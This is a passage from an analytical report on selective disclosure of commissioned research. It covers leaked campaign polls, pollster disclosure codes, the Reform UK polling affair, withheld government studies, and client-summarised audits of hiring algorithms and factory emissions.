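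Keohokalole lost to Case by 40,848 votes to 63,784, a gap of 21 points among valid votes, according to the State of Hawaii's *Primary Election 2026* (2026). The second poll therefore missed by 28 points. Silver's old rule of subtracting 6 points would still have left Keohokalole a point ahead. As in Cantor's case, selective release cannot explain an error of that size.

The campaign may have believed its poll, since Civil Beat (2026) reported that the result shocked Keohokalole's camp in particular. If so, the leak was selective but not dishonest, and voters were misled because nobody else had polled the race. Case had benefited from a leaked poll in 2010. According to Roll Call's *Hawaii* (2010), he cited a memo from a Democratic Party survey as proof that he was the only Democrat who could win a special election. The poll put him 2 points behind the Republican and 14 ahead of the other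 Democrat.

### A campaign that published a losing poll

Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist, was the favorite in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor on August 11, and her campaign published no internal polls. The campaign of David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive, published internal polls, and they showed him losing. *Crowley Surging as Democratic Primary Reaches Final Days* (Randolph, 2026), a memo dated August 5, reports the results of a survey of 753 likely voters that Public Policy Polling had just completed for Crowley's campaign.

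Randolph, who worked for Crowley, argued that the poll had too many young voters. People over 65 made up 38% of its sample but had cast 52% of the votes in the August 2022 primary. The campaign therefore recalculated the results with the 2022 age mix. The memo also reported respondents' answers before and after they heard information about the candidates. Campaigns call the later answers the "informed" ballot.

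| Question | As Public Policy Polling measured it | With the 2022 age mix |
|---|---|---|
| Four candidates | Hong 42, Crowley 24 | Hong 36, Crowley 27 |
| Hong against Crowley | Hong 52, Crowley 33 | Hong 48, Crowley 37 |
| Four candidates, informed | Hong 39, Crowley 29 | Hong 32, Crowley 32 |
| Hong against Crowley, informed | Hong 47, Crowley 38 | Crowley 42, Hong 41 |

The table shows how much each choice changes the result. In the four-candidate question, Crowley starts 18 points behind. Changing the age mix alone cuts this to 9 points, and giving voters information alone cuts it to 10. Together they produce a tie. The lead for Crowley in the memo's first sentence appears only in the last row. A campaign that released only that row would have shown him a point ahead, using the same interviews that put him 19 points behind.

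Publishing a losing poll made sense because people expected worse. State Navigate's *Wisconsin 2026 Democratic Primaries* (2026) reports an independent survey of 1,473 likely voters from August 3 to 6, in which Hong led by 22 points. Compared with that, Crowley's 18-point deficit was slightly good news, and a tie was very good news. Jung and Kwon's model predicts such releases after bad news from outside. Before the adjustments, Crowley's poll and the independent one differed by only 4 points, which is within sampling error.

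Crowley won, with 39.78% to Hong's 39.37%. The adjusted poll came very close to this result, but that doesn't prove the adjustments were right. In the last survey by Marquette Law School, an independent pollster that telephones voters, Hong had 38% in late July, Crowley had 7% and 34% were undecided. *A Look at 2026 Primary Polling in Wisconsin* (Franklin, 2026) concludes from this that the great majority of late deciders chose Crowley. Franklin, who directs the Marquette poll, told the Washington Examiner that its samples did not appear to contain too many young or very liberal voters. By his account, the poll measured Hong's support correctly and the race changed afterward.

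The informed question may have predicted some of that movement, since Crowley's side was running television advertisements with similar aims and the governor was campaigning with him. But the memo doesn't include what respondents were told, so outsiders can't judge how closely it resembled what voters later learned. The age adjustment alone would have left Crowley 9 points behind.

The independent polls had consequences too. Mandela Barnes, a former lieutenant governor, quit the race on July 30, saying it was clear who the nominee would be. In the five polls before he left, he averaged 21% and Crowley 12%. Polls may also have helped voters who wanted to stop Hong choose among her opponents. Chaz Nuttycombe, who founded State Navigate, told Axios (2026) that his last poll had received more than 10,000 visits from in and around Wisconsin, and he speculated that many came from people making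 that choice. If he is right, an accurate early poll can change how people vote, so that its numbers no longer match the result.

### Advocacy polls and their wording

Advocacy groups commission polls for similar reasons, and usually announce what they are trying to show. In May 2026, the League of American Workers, founded by a former Trump campaign spokesman, paid for a survey of Michigan's Democratic Senate primary. MIRS reported that Stevens led El-Sayed 35–31 in the survey, while polls from El-Sayed's side showed him well ahead. The League's pollster interviewed 1,456 registered voters from online panels, while most pollsters limit primary polls to likely voters. Including people who may not vote can change a result as much as the wording of a question, and headlines rarely include this detail.

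Other sponsors asked which Democrat could win in November. The left-wing Working Families Party posted on its website a memo by the progressive pollster Data for Progress, *General Election Poll Shows Abdul El-Sayed Democrats' Strongest Option Against Mike Rogers* (2026). The survey of 709 likely voters put El-Sayed ahead of Rogers, the Republican, by 47–46, and Stevens behind Rogers by 45–46. Support for the two Democrats differed by 2 points, or about 14 respondents. The same people answered both questions, which makes the comparison more precise than one between separate polls. But if 100 of them backed only one of the two Democrats, chance alone would often produce a difference of 10 respondents.

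The memo prints the biographies and attacks that respondents heard, so readers can check the wording for bias. After the biographies, each Democrat had gained a point against Rogers, so the headline gap between them was still 2 points. The information in Crowley's poll, by contrast, gained him 8 to 10 points.

The attacks are harder to interpret. The attack on El-Sayed focused on his radicalism and his links to a controversial commentator, and 55% of voters found it unconvincing. The attack on Stevens focused on corporate donors and money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, and 53% found it convincing. Data for Progress concludes that El-Sayed can better withstand negative messages. That may be true, but the attack on Stevens may simply have been better. To distinguish between these explanations, the survey would have needed several attacks on each candidate, preferably written by their opponents.

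El-Sayed's campaign made a similar claim on even less evidence. Abdul for Senate's *New Poll Finds Dr. Abdul El-Sayed Strongest General Election Candidate* (2026) promotes a Zenith Research poll in which El-Sayed led Rogers by 3 points, McMorrow led Rogers by 2 and Stevens led Rogers by 1. The release reports these figures below its headline, and they show the three candidates doing about equally well.

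The Data for Progress poll may also be a case of selective release. The interviews ended on June 22 and the memo is dated July 10, so there was time to see the results before deciding whether to publish them. The methodology note gives the dates, sample and weighting, but doesn't name a sponsor or mention whether there were other polls. If a survey had found Stevens 2 points stronger, the same organizations would have had little reason to publish it.

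## Disclosure rules for polls and government research

The Data for Progress memo on Michigan's Senate race gave the dates, sample and weighting but no sponsor. The internal polls from Hawaii's primary reached the press without even a pollster's name. Polling associations have publication-triggered rules, which require members to disclose such details only after some of a poll's results become public. A commission-triggered rule applies once a client has ordered or completed the research, even if no one wants to publish it. Drug trial registration works this way, and Canada has a similar rule for its federal government's polls.

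### What pollsters must disclose, and when

The main American rules are in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended in June. A pollster must disclose twelve items as soon as the results go out, including the sponsor, the exact questions, how the pollster found respondents, the dates, the number of interviews, the weighting and any use of AI. More technical details, such as the figures needed to calculate a response rate, are due within 30 days of a request. David Crowley's memo was dated August 5 and Wisconsin voted on August 11, so a reporter who asked for those figures at once might have received them more than three weeks after the election.

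British pollsters have less time. Under the British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure*, a member has two working days after publication to post its full tables, sampling method and weighting, or it must supply them on request. Polls of voting intentions must also carry a standard warning that a party's true support has a 9 in 10 chance of lying within 4 points of the estimate. The Council bases this range on how accurate polls were at recent general elections. Like an ordinary margin of error, the range is too narrow for a poll that a party released because it was the most favourable of several.

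Two international associations, ESOMAR for market research and WAPOR for public opinion research, recommend a shorter deadline than the British one. Their *ESOMAR/WAPOR Guideline on Opinion Polls and Published Surveys* (2014) advises pollsters and the media to post full details within 24 hours. If an internal campaign poll becomes public, its report must state that the data were collected for a political client.

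| | AAPOR | British Polling Council | ESOMAR and WAPOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main details due | With the results | Within two working days | Within 24 hours (recommended) |
| Whom the pollster must name | The sponsor, and the original source of the money if different | The client | The sponsor, meaning whoever paid |
| Client publishes part of a private poll | No separate rule | Details of the published findings, plus any others that bear on them | Same rules as for a poll meant for publication |
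| Client misstates the results | Pollster must correct the error | Pollster must release findings that cast doubt on the published ones | Pollster must reserve the right to publish the whole study |

None of the four associations requires a pollster to disclose how many other polls the client commissioned. Without that number, readers can't adjust a published lead to account for the client choosing which poll to publish.

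### When part of a private poll comes out

The British rules cover private polls in the most detail. A client may keep its poll confidential, but if its own staff or agents publish any of the results, the pollster must publish the details behind them. John Curtice, a political scientist and former president of the Council, explained on an LSE blog that leaking results to just one or two chosen journalists triggers this duty. The client can keep the remaining findings private unless they concern the same topics or cast doubt on the published ones, or unless the order of the questions could have affected the published answers. If these rules had applied in Wisconsin and Crowley's campaign had published only the result that put him a point ahead, the pollster would also have had to release the result that put him 19 points behind.

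The duty probably applies only to the published survey. The rule refers to question order and to the topics of the published questions, so "other findings" seems to mean the rest of the same questionnaire. A party with four bad polls and one good one could publish only the good one, with complete tables, and comply. Even if the Council read the rule more broadly, the party could avoid it by hiring five firms, none of which would know what the others had found.

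A client can also keep its name out of the press by leaking anonymously. In May 2014 the Guardian published results from a private poll that the firm ICM had conducted in four constituencies held by Britain's Liberal Democrats. According to the British Polling Council's *Statement concerning private polls*, ICM immediately published its tables and method, but described the client only as a "member of the Liberal Democrats". The Council's officers decided that ICM need not say more, because a pollster must name a client only if the client or somebody acting for it released the results. ICM did not know who had leaked these.

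Readers were therefore not told that the polling had been commissioned by Matthew Oakeshott, a Liberal Democrat peer who wanted the party to replace its leader, Nick Clegg. He soon acknowledged this. The officers applied the rule as written, but it gives a client who leaks a poll carefully more privacy than one who publishes it openly.

A client's name doesn't always show who funded a poll. The British Polling Council's *YouGov MRP poll for Conservative Britain Alliance* concerns a poll that the Daily Telegraph published in January 2024. Readers who had never heard of the Alliance would not learn from its name whose money paid for the poll. AAPOR's requirement to name the original source of funding would tell them more, provided that the pollster knows the source.

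### When the client misstates the results

Under AAPOR's code, pollsters must correct factual distortions of their data, including those made by clients. They must try to reach everyone who received the false claim, and if the client made the claim publicly, the correction must appear in as similar a forum as possible. If a client misreports a figure in a newspaper, for example, the pollster should seek a correction in a newspaper, and a note on the firm's website would probably not be enough. Differences over interpretation do not necessarily count as distortions.

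Pollsters also promise to keep a client's findings confidential unless the client expressly authorizes their release. The two promises can conflict. If a campaign truthfully reports that its candidate leads by 3 points among certain voters but falsely claims that she leads among all voters, the pollster can call the claim false but can't prove it without publishing the overall figure, which the client may have kept private. AAPOR does not specify which duty comes first.

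ESOMAR and WAPOR avoid the conflict by telling pollsters that the contract must reserve their right to publish the total study if the client publishes a shortened version that distorts the results, an unforeseen abridged version, or anything that breaks their agreement. ESOMAR and WAPOR also note that some contracts let the pollster examine and approve the client's publication, which reverses the usual approval right. The pollster can veto only the client's account of the results, and the client can still decide to publish nothing.

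The British Polling Council handles only complaints that a pollster failed to disclose something. Its *Making A Complaint* page directs complaints about press reports of polls to the press and broadcasting regulators, and complaints about question wording or survey ethics to the Market Research Society, the industry's professional body. The Council's officers decide disclosure complaints first, and if the pollster rejects their decision that it must release more, a sub-committee makes the final ruling.

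### Enforcement and the Reform UK polls

These associations have little power over their members and almost none over clients. AAPOR's code lists no penalties, although members agree to supply detailed information if the association formally investigates their work. AAPOR can also criticize a firm publicly. Research Live's *AAPOR calls out Strategic Vision over poll disclosure* reports that AAPOR criticized the firm after trying for more than a year to get information about its polls of the 2008 presidential primaries in New Hampshire and Wisconsin.

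In September 2026, Channel 4 News and Verbatim, an investigative journalism organization, reported that an undercover team posing as a wealthy American donor had paid for three polls commissioned by Reform UK, Nigel Farage's right-wing party. JL Partners conducted the polls, which cost £32,500 in total. The Times and the Telegraph had reported the results without knowing that the party was involved. The British Polling Council concluded that there had clearly been breaches of its disclosure rules, according to Research Live's *News report on Reform donations prompts polling questions*. The Market Research Society referred the matter to its standards board.

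JL Partners replied that the payment came from a company called IL Office LLC, which it had believed to be the family office of a British philanthropist. It said it had known that the company had some relationship with Reform, but not what kind, and had respected the relationship as private. Reform denied any wrongdoing and called the affair a hoax. DW reported that the party's head of policy, James Orr, told reporters that the party had not commissioned the research and that it "wasn't Reform UK's poll". A rule that requires the pollster to name "the client" is open to dispute if a payer, an adviser and a party can each deny being the client.

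*Farage knows what a poll is worth* (Monaghan, 2026), a highly critical commentary, reports that Reform's internal investigation concluded that one of Farage's advisers, Dan Jukes, had commissioned the polls personally. But in the report Reform published, Orr thanks the supposed backer for a poll that gave the campaign "massive momentum and public credibility". The British Polling Council can suspend or expel members, yet JL Partners was still on its membership list in late October. Monaghan cites a Politico report of a leaked meeting at which the Council's president, Jane Green, warned that a legal challenge to any sanctions could put officers' homes at risk. Another person at the meeting said the Council's income was £4,000. These remarks are second-hand, but they would explain why the Council identified a breach quickly and has been slow to punish it.

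JL Partners stands by the accuracy of its polls. In The House's *The cost of concealment* (2026), Alastair McCapra, head of the Chartered Institute of Public Relations, points out that nobody had suggested they were inaccurate. He thinks a client may lead with its strongest finding and frame it for its audience, but should not conceal its identity. By that standard, a client that names itself could still publish only the most favourable of five polls.

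### Polls that nobody mentions

These duties don't apply if a client never mentions its poll. An AAPOR member who revealed a client's embarrassing unpublished poll without permission would break the code. Luke Tryl, of the polling company More in Common, told The News Agents in *Can we no longer trust political polling?* that organizations sometimes get their polling back and decide not to publish it. Nobody outside the polling firms can count how often this happens.

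A House of Lords committee reported that Britain had no formal regulation of political polling apart from a ban on publishing results during voting. It therefore addressed its main recommendations to the British Polling Council instead of the government.

ESOMAR and WAPOR note that under some contracts, if a client doesn't publish research it commissioned for publication, the pollster may release the findings after a specified period or repeat the survey for another client. A sponsor that signs such a contract can delay a bad result but can't stop the pollster from eventually releasing it. The associations don't require this term, however, and a campaign that wants to decide later whether to publish can commission the poll for private use.

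### Canada's deposit rule

Canada's Federal Accountability Act of 2006 amended two laws to require reports on federal public opinion research. Under the Financial Administration Act, every federal contract for such research must now provide for a written report. Under the Library and Archives of Canada Act, the department that commissioned the research must send the report to the national archive within six months of the end of data collection, and the archive makes it available to the public. The deadline doesn't depend on when the results are announced, so a minister can't avoid it by staying silent.

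The requirement for a written report addressed a known form of evasion, in which some departments had accepted spoken briefings from their pollsters, leaving no document for anyone to request. The Conservative Party promised in the 2006 election to ban spoken reports and publish federal polling automatically, and it passed the law after it won.

The rule covers only research done under contract for the government's exclusive use. It excludes work by a department's own staff, polls that the governing party buys for itself, and syndicated surveys, which polling firms sell to many subscribers. A government could therefore move its most sensitive questions to party pollsters, whose polls, like any other firm's, fall under disclosure rules only once they are published. The six-month deadline also means that if a department polls the public about a bill in January and Parliament votes on it in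 May, members may vote without seeing the results.

Federal spending on opinion research fell sharply in the years after the law took effect. Disclosure could be one reason, since in Henry's model of hidden research a sponsor forced to disclose everything may commission less. But the same government was also deliberately cutting this spending after criticism of its size, so the fall is weak evidence about the effect of disclosure.

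### Governments that delay or refuse

British departments have made a similar promise, but no law requires them to keep it. Under the government's publication protocol for social research, departments should publish within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version. A minister can easily ignore this, as happened at the Department for Work and Pensions.

The department had hired the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) to interview people about how they used their disability benefits and whether the money met their needs. NatCen delivered its report in 2020. The department had still not published it when it opened a public consultation on the future of health and disability benefits in July 2021. Parliament's Work and Pensions Committee asked for the report, but the minister in charge, Thérèse Coffey, refused. She argued that ministers needed a protected space to develop policy.

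A parliamentary committee can order an outside organization to hand over documents, but not a secretary of state. In January 2022 the committee, chaired by the Labour MP Stephen Timms, therefore demanded the report from NatCen. NatCen complied, and the committee published it in early February. According to the report, the benefits had helped people, but some of those with little other income still struggled to pay for essentials such as food, rent and heating. Because the study consisted of in-depth interviews, it could show what kinds of needs went unmet but not how many claimants had them.

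The committee succeeded only because it knew that the study existed and NatCen still had a copy. A contract requiring NatCen to return or destroy its material, as Facebook's research agreement does with confidential information, could have left NatCen without one. This gives evaluators a practical reason to insist on keeping a copy of their work, even when they aren't allowed to publish it themselves.

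People who aren't on a committee can use the Freedom of Information Act. Tommy Sheppard, then a Scottish National Party MP, used it to request the Cabinet Office's polling on attitudes to the Union between Scotland and the rest of the United Kingdom, and the Cabinet Office refused. The Act lets departments withhold information about policy they are still developing, unless the public interest in releasing it outweighs the public interest in withholding it. Once the government has made its decision, this exemption no longer covers statistical information used as background to it. Policy on a subject like the Union has no obvious end date, so a department can argue for years that the decision is still to come.

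Both sides in such a dispute can appeal to fairness. A government that publishes its polling on the Union shows its opponents which arguments persuade Scottish voters. If it keeps the polling secret, taxpayers who support independence help pay for research that only the other side can use.

Researchers who study less politically charged subjects also come under pressure from funders. For *"He who pays the piper calls the tune"*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) contacted researchers from 208 trials of programs on diet, exercise, sexual health, smoking and substance use, and half (104) replied. Of those, 18% reported at least one of seven kinds of suppression in connection with their trial. The most common, reported by 9%, was a funder's reluctance to have results published because it considered them unfavorable. McCrabb and colleagues found no strong association between suppression and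 the type of funder or the region.

The 18% figure is based on about 19 people, and researchers with a grievance may have been more willing to reply. But the team sampled from published papers, so it missed anyone whose funder had stopped publication completely, which biases the figure downward. Such a survey could have included Dong only after Knoll stopped blocking publication. The survey therefore mostly measures pressure that failed or that led to changes and delays.

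### The case for private government polling

Governments have reasons to keep some polling private for a time. Officials need to test ideas they may abandon, and publishing a poll on, say, a new tax could convince voters that ministers had already decided to introduce it. A department preparing a vaccination campaign may want to test misleading claims on respondents to learn how to answer them, and publishing the poll could spread those claims. A government in trade talks doesn't want the other side to know which concessions its voters would accept. If officials expected every result to become public at once, they might also stop asking questions with embarrassing answers, and policy would be worse informed.

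These arguments are stronger for delay than for permanent secrecy. By the time a proposal has become law or a negotiation has ended, a poll about it is much less sensitive. A fixed delay like Canada's also treats good and bad results alike, as a patent delay does. Coffey's "protected space" had no end date, and she invoked it after she had the results.

A six-month limit is poorly suited to long negotiations and questions such as Scottish independence. A government could still publish the title, date, cost and pollster of every confidential study as soon as fieldwork ends, and let an independent official decide whether a longer delay is justified. Opponents would learn which subjects the government had asked about, which is sometimes sensitive in itself. But they would know what to request later, and a committee like Timms's would not have to find out some other way that a report existed.

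## Audits that the client summarises for the public

A parliamentary committee could read NatCen's report on disability benefits because it had the power to demand a copy. Outsiders have no such power over a private company that commissions an audit of itself. The company receives the report and tells the public what the auditor found, and even people who know the report exists may have no way to check the company's account against it.

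Clients often summarise audits of their algorithms for the public. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, said there were only 10 to 20 reputable firms. The industry had no standard for what an audit should include, and nondisclosure agreements almost always covered the reports. Chowdhury said she had turned down work when companies demanded to review an audit before its public release.

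Many companies prefer not to be audited. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who runs an auditing firm, told The Markup that lawyers worry about finding a problem the company can't fix, because it would then lose "plausible deniability". She said this was the most common reason she didn't get a job. The companies that do commission audits are therefore probably those that expect a fairly good result.

### HireVue's announcement and its auditor's report

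HireVue sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Applicants answer interview questions on a webcam and play short games, and algorithms turn the results into scores for qualities such as communication and adaptability. The highest-ranked applicants go on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked are rejected, and a human reviews the rest. Critics accused the software of bias and objected particularly to its analysis of applicants' faces. HireVue hired O'Neil's firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), which did the audit in April and May 2020.

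HireVue (2021) announced the results on January 12, under a headline about its "commitment to transparent and ethical use of AI". It quoted one finding, that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the sentence begins "The assessments", meaning the one type of assessment that ORCAA had audited. HireVue's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), quoted the sentence in a blog post the same day, *Industry leadership*, as "The HireVue assessments work as advertised", without brackets around the added word.

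| | HireVue's account | ORCAA's report |
|---|---|---|
| What the audit covered | An assessment for early-career applicants, followed by a quotation about "[HireVue] assessments" | Only ready-made assessments for early-career applicants, and none of those built for particular clients |
| How typical this was | "Representative" | "Not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business |
| Analysis of faces | Removed from all new assessments | Still in some older models, to be removed as each came up for annual review |
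| Improvements | Further collaboration with ORCAA | ORCAA took HireVue's word on which fixes were complete |

HireVue told The Markup that it had been transparent because it had made the report available and its press release specified the type of assessment. It also said that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use and that the two had chosen a representative one. The claim of transparency is fair, but the claim that the case was representative conflicts with the report, in which ORCAA wrote that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case because hard cases are more instructive. An auditor can learn a lot from an unusual case, but the result doesn't show how the rest of the company's products behave.

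The finding was also narrower than "fairness" suggests. ORCAA looked at whether the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. If the reviewers share a bias, software that copies them accurately will share it too. HireVue's main legal test was the four-fifths rule, under which a group's pass rate should be at least 80% of that of the group with the highest pass rate. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.93 and the software meets the rule. HireVue ran these tests itself. ORCAA reviewed documents and interviewed staff, a client and outside groups, including some that represented minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It did not examine the code or the training data, although Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access.

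The audit still prompted an analysis that revealed a problem in HireVue's software. The software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little speech, and this rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a main cause. HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap. Closing the gap doesn't show whether the new scores were fair, and ORCAA did not independently check any of the fixes.

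Readers who wanted to compare the two accounts could get the report only by accepting HireVue's legal agreement. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, downloaded it and concluded that the announcement misrepresented it. In *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (2021), he wrote that he would have quoted the relevant passages, but he had been forced to agree "not to share the document in any way". Readers could not check his claim against the report without signing the same agreement. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* also mentions the legal agreement required to read the eight-page report.

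Engler wrote that ORCAA's audit made it clear the firm had proposed a more holistic examination, but the report contains no such proposal. If he had been free to quote the report, readers could have spotted his mistake as easily as HireVue's.

O'Neil, who was best placed to settle the argument, declined to comment to Engler and told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. Neither article gives her reason. A pollster bound by AAPOR's code would have had to seek a correction if a client had publicly distorted a poll, but algorithm auditors had no such code. The report itself gave critics little support, since ORCAA ended it by praising HireVue for choosing to have an audit when most companies do not.

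By April 2022 the full audit reports on both HireVue and pymetrics were available to download, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). The article noted that ORCAA's audit of HireVue was not comprehensive, but also wrote that ORCAA had said HireVue "passed", a word that does not appear in ORCAA's report.

### pymetrics, whose auditors could publish

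pymetrics sold similar software and made a different arrangement. It trained a separate screening algorithm for each client firm and tried to make the results fair across groups. In 2020 it let Christo Wilson and other researchers at Northeastern University check whether it kept that commitment, and the researchers negotiated the right to publish what they found.

The researchers who audited pymetrics called their work a "cooperative audit". According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), pymetrics employees introduced them to the system, helped them with the code and supplied the information they asked for. The researchers published their conclusion in 2021: "pymetrics passed the audit, subject to the qualifications and limitations we state". They stated the verdict and its limits in the same document, so anyone repeating the verdict could check the limits.

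Cooperation had drawbacks. pymetrics paid for the audit, some of its employees were co-authors of the paper, and it could update its software before facing any consequences. A published pass could therefore describe a system that the company had repaired during the audit. Such repairs are good for applicants, but they make the pass weaker evidence of how the software had performed earlier. Readers could at least see from the employees' names on the paper that the company had taken part, whereas most of the drug trial papers that Kasenda and colleagues examined did not disclose the sponsor's rights.

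The right to publish probably mattered less here than it would have after a bad result, since companies are usually happy to have a passing result published. It was valuable mainly because the researchers settled it before anyone knew the result.

### Facebook's assessment of India

Facebook, now Meta, hired the American law firm Foley Hoag to assess the company's effect on human rights in India, its largest market, with about 340 million users. Critics accused Facebook of spreading hate speech against Indian Muslims. Accounts differ on whether the company commissioned the assessment in 2019 or 2020. Foley Hoag interviewed more than 40 activists, journalists and members of civil society groups, according to a TIME report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook accused of whitewashing long awaited human rights report on India*.

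Rights groups waited nearly two years for the results. In late 2021 they told the Wall Street Journal that Facebook had narrowed the scope of the draft and was delaying its release. WBCSD's *Facebook stalling report on human rights impact in India allege whistleblowers* repeats the allegation. In January 2022 the groups sent the company a joint letter accusing it of stalling.

In July 2022 Meta published its first annual human rights report, which had four pages on India. A Reuters story in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn said they included a summary of the law firm's human rights impact assessment of India. In the summary, Meta said the firm had noted the potential for "salient human rights risks" such as advocacy of hatred. The campaign group Access Now, in a statement reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now calls on Meta to disclose India´s Human Rights Impact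 Assesment* (2022), objected that the pages left out the firm's analysis, conclusions and recommendations, blamed third parties and stressed that Meta did not agree with the findings. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argued in *Meta* that the company had not released even a summary. Human Rights Watch's *Meta and Hate Speech in India* (2022) reports that Meta then told the organisation it had no plans to publish anything more.

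Without Foley Hoag's report, outsiders cannot judge the accuracy of Meta's four-page summary. Meta may have fairly summarised a vague report or unfairly summarised a damning one. Readers know that Meta disagreed with the findings, but they cannot assess its objection without seeing what it objected to. The people who gave interviews cannot find out how the lawyers assessed their evidence. Foley Hoag was less free than Northeastern's researchers to tell them, because law firms owe their clients confidentiality.

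Meta had possible reasons for caution, but they don't explain withholding every recommendation. Some of those interviewed may have faced danger if their names or descriptions became public, but names are easy to remove. The report may also have contained legal advice, which could have gone into a separate document. This is one of the few cases that come close to Grossman's box of apples, because readers knew that Meta had the finished report. They therefore had good grounds to assume that its contents were unflattering.

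| Audit | Who released the findings | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|
| HireVue, by ORCAA (2020) | HireVue | A press release with one finding, and the full report for those who accepted HireVue's terms |
| pymetrics, by Northeastern University researchers (2020) | The researchers | A paper with the findings, the method and the limits |
| Facebook in India, by Foley Hoag | Meta | Four pages written by Meta |

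Researchers have also audited software without the company's consent. The Gender Shades study found racial and gender bias in commercial facial recognition tools and named IBM and Microsoft. According to The Markup, public pressure from such audits is one of the few things that sometimes push companies to fix problems. These researchers need no permission to publish, but they can examine only what a company sells or shows to outsiders.

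### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A published report can still be too favorable to the client. Engler argued that auditors have no clear reason to be critical when "the company they're auditing is the one writing the check", because an audit involves many subjective choices that can tip it in the client's favor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a version of this claim in a field experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

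Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends the report to the factory and the regulator. Under the rules, auditors needed a certificate, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for filing false reports. But the factories chose and paid them. Factories in the study's control group paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

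The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 as they were. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
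- Engineering colleges made unannounced return visits to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some factories in the control group without the auditors' knowledge, so that the team could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. The clearest example is suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors reported that 73% of control-group factories emitted between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of the factories above the limit, and the colleges found 59%.

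| Readings for particulate matter between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Check by engineering colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Making up a result just under the limit was convenient because it kept the factory legal without looking too good. Under the reform, the share of readings just under the limit fell by almost half, but auditors still reported far more of them than the colleges found. Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

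Some auditing firms worked in both groups at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' reports across the two groups and found that the same firms reported higher pollution when the factory was not their customer. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. Factories also responded to the reform, and their measured pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites, where the regulator's penalties were harshest.

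The reform reduced false reporting in the audits that auditors filed, but it did not significantly change the share of factories that filed none, about 30% in a given year. When the team reweighted the results to make the factories that filed resemble the whole sample, the reduction in false reports shrank from 23 to 19 percentage points, which is still large.

The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked, and checks would do less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win the next contract.

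The experiment tested the effect of who chooses, pays and checks the auditor, not who publishes the report. In both groups the auditor sent the report to the regulator, and the factories could not block it. The experiment also doesn't show how large the effect would be for hiring software or AI models. In Gujarat, a second measurement could expose a false environmental audit, but many judgments about software and models have no correct reading to compare against. The experiment does show that a rule requiring publication could lead to many false reports being published if the sponsor still picks the auditor. A company's rights over publication and its power to hire and fire auditors are separate problems, and the laws below deal with them unevenly.

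### Hiring tools in New York and platforms in Europe

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website, but it need not publish the full report. The summary must give the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and the ratio of that rate to the rate of the most-selected group. The employer may not redact these figures, although the auditor may leave very small groups out of the ratios.

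In January 2023, HireVue announced that it had hired DCI Consulting Group to audit its algorithms under the city's proposed rules and would publish the results on its website (HireVue, 2023). Its earlier audit had supplied a sentence for a press release, but this one had to report numbers in a set form, which are harder to quote selectively.

Lucas Wright, a researcher at Cornell University, and colleagues (2024) examined the websites of 391 employers and found audit results on only 18 and notices telling applicants about the tools on 13. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law by posting no audit, since some had no such tool and others could decide that their tool did not "substantially" assist decisions and so fell outside the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". As in Dye's model, outsiders can't tell why an employer posted nothing, but here the employer itself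 decides whether it has anything to post. It also has a reason to post nothing, since a poor published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

The city could have investigated but did little. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

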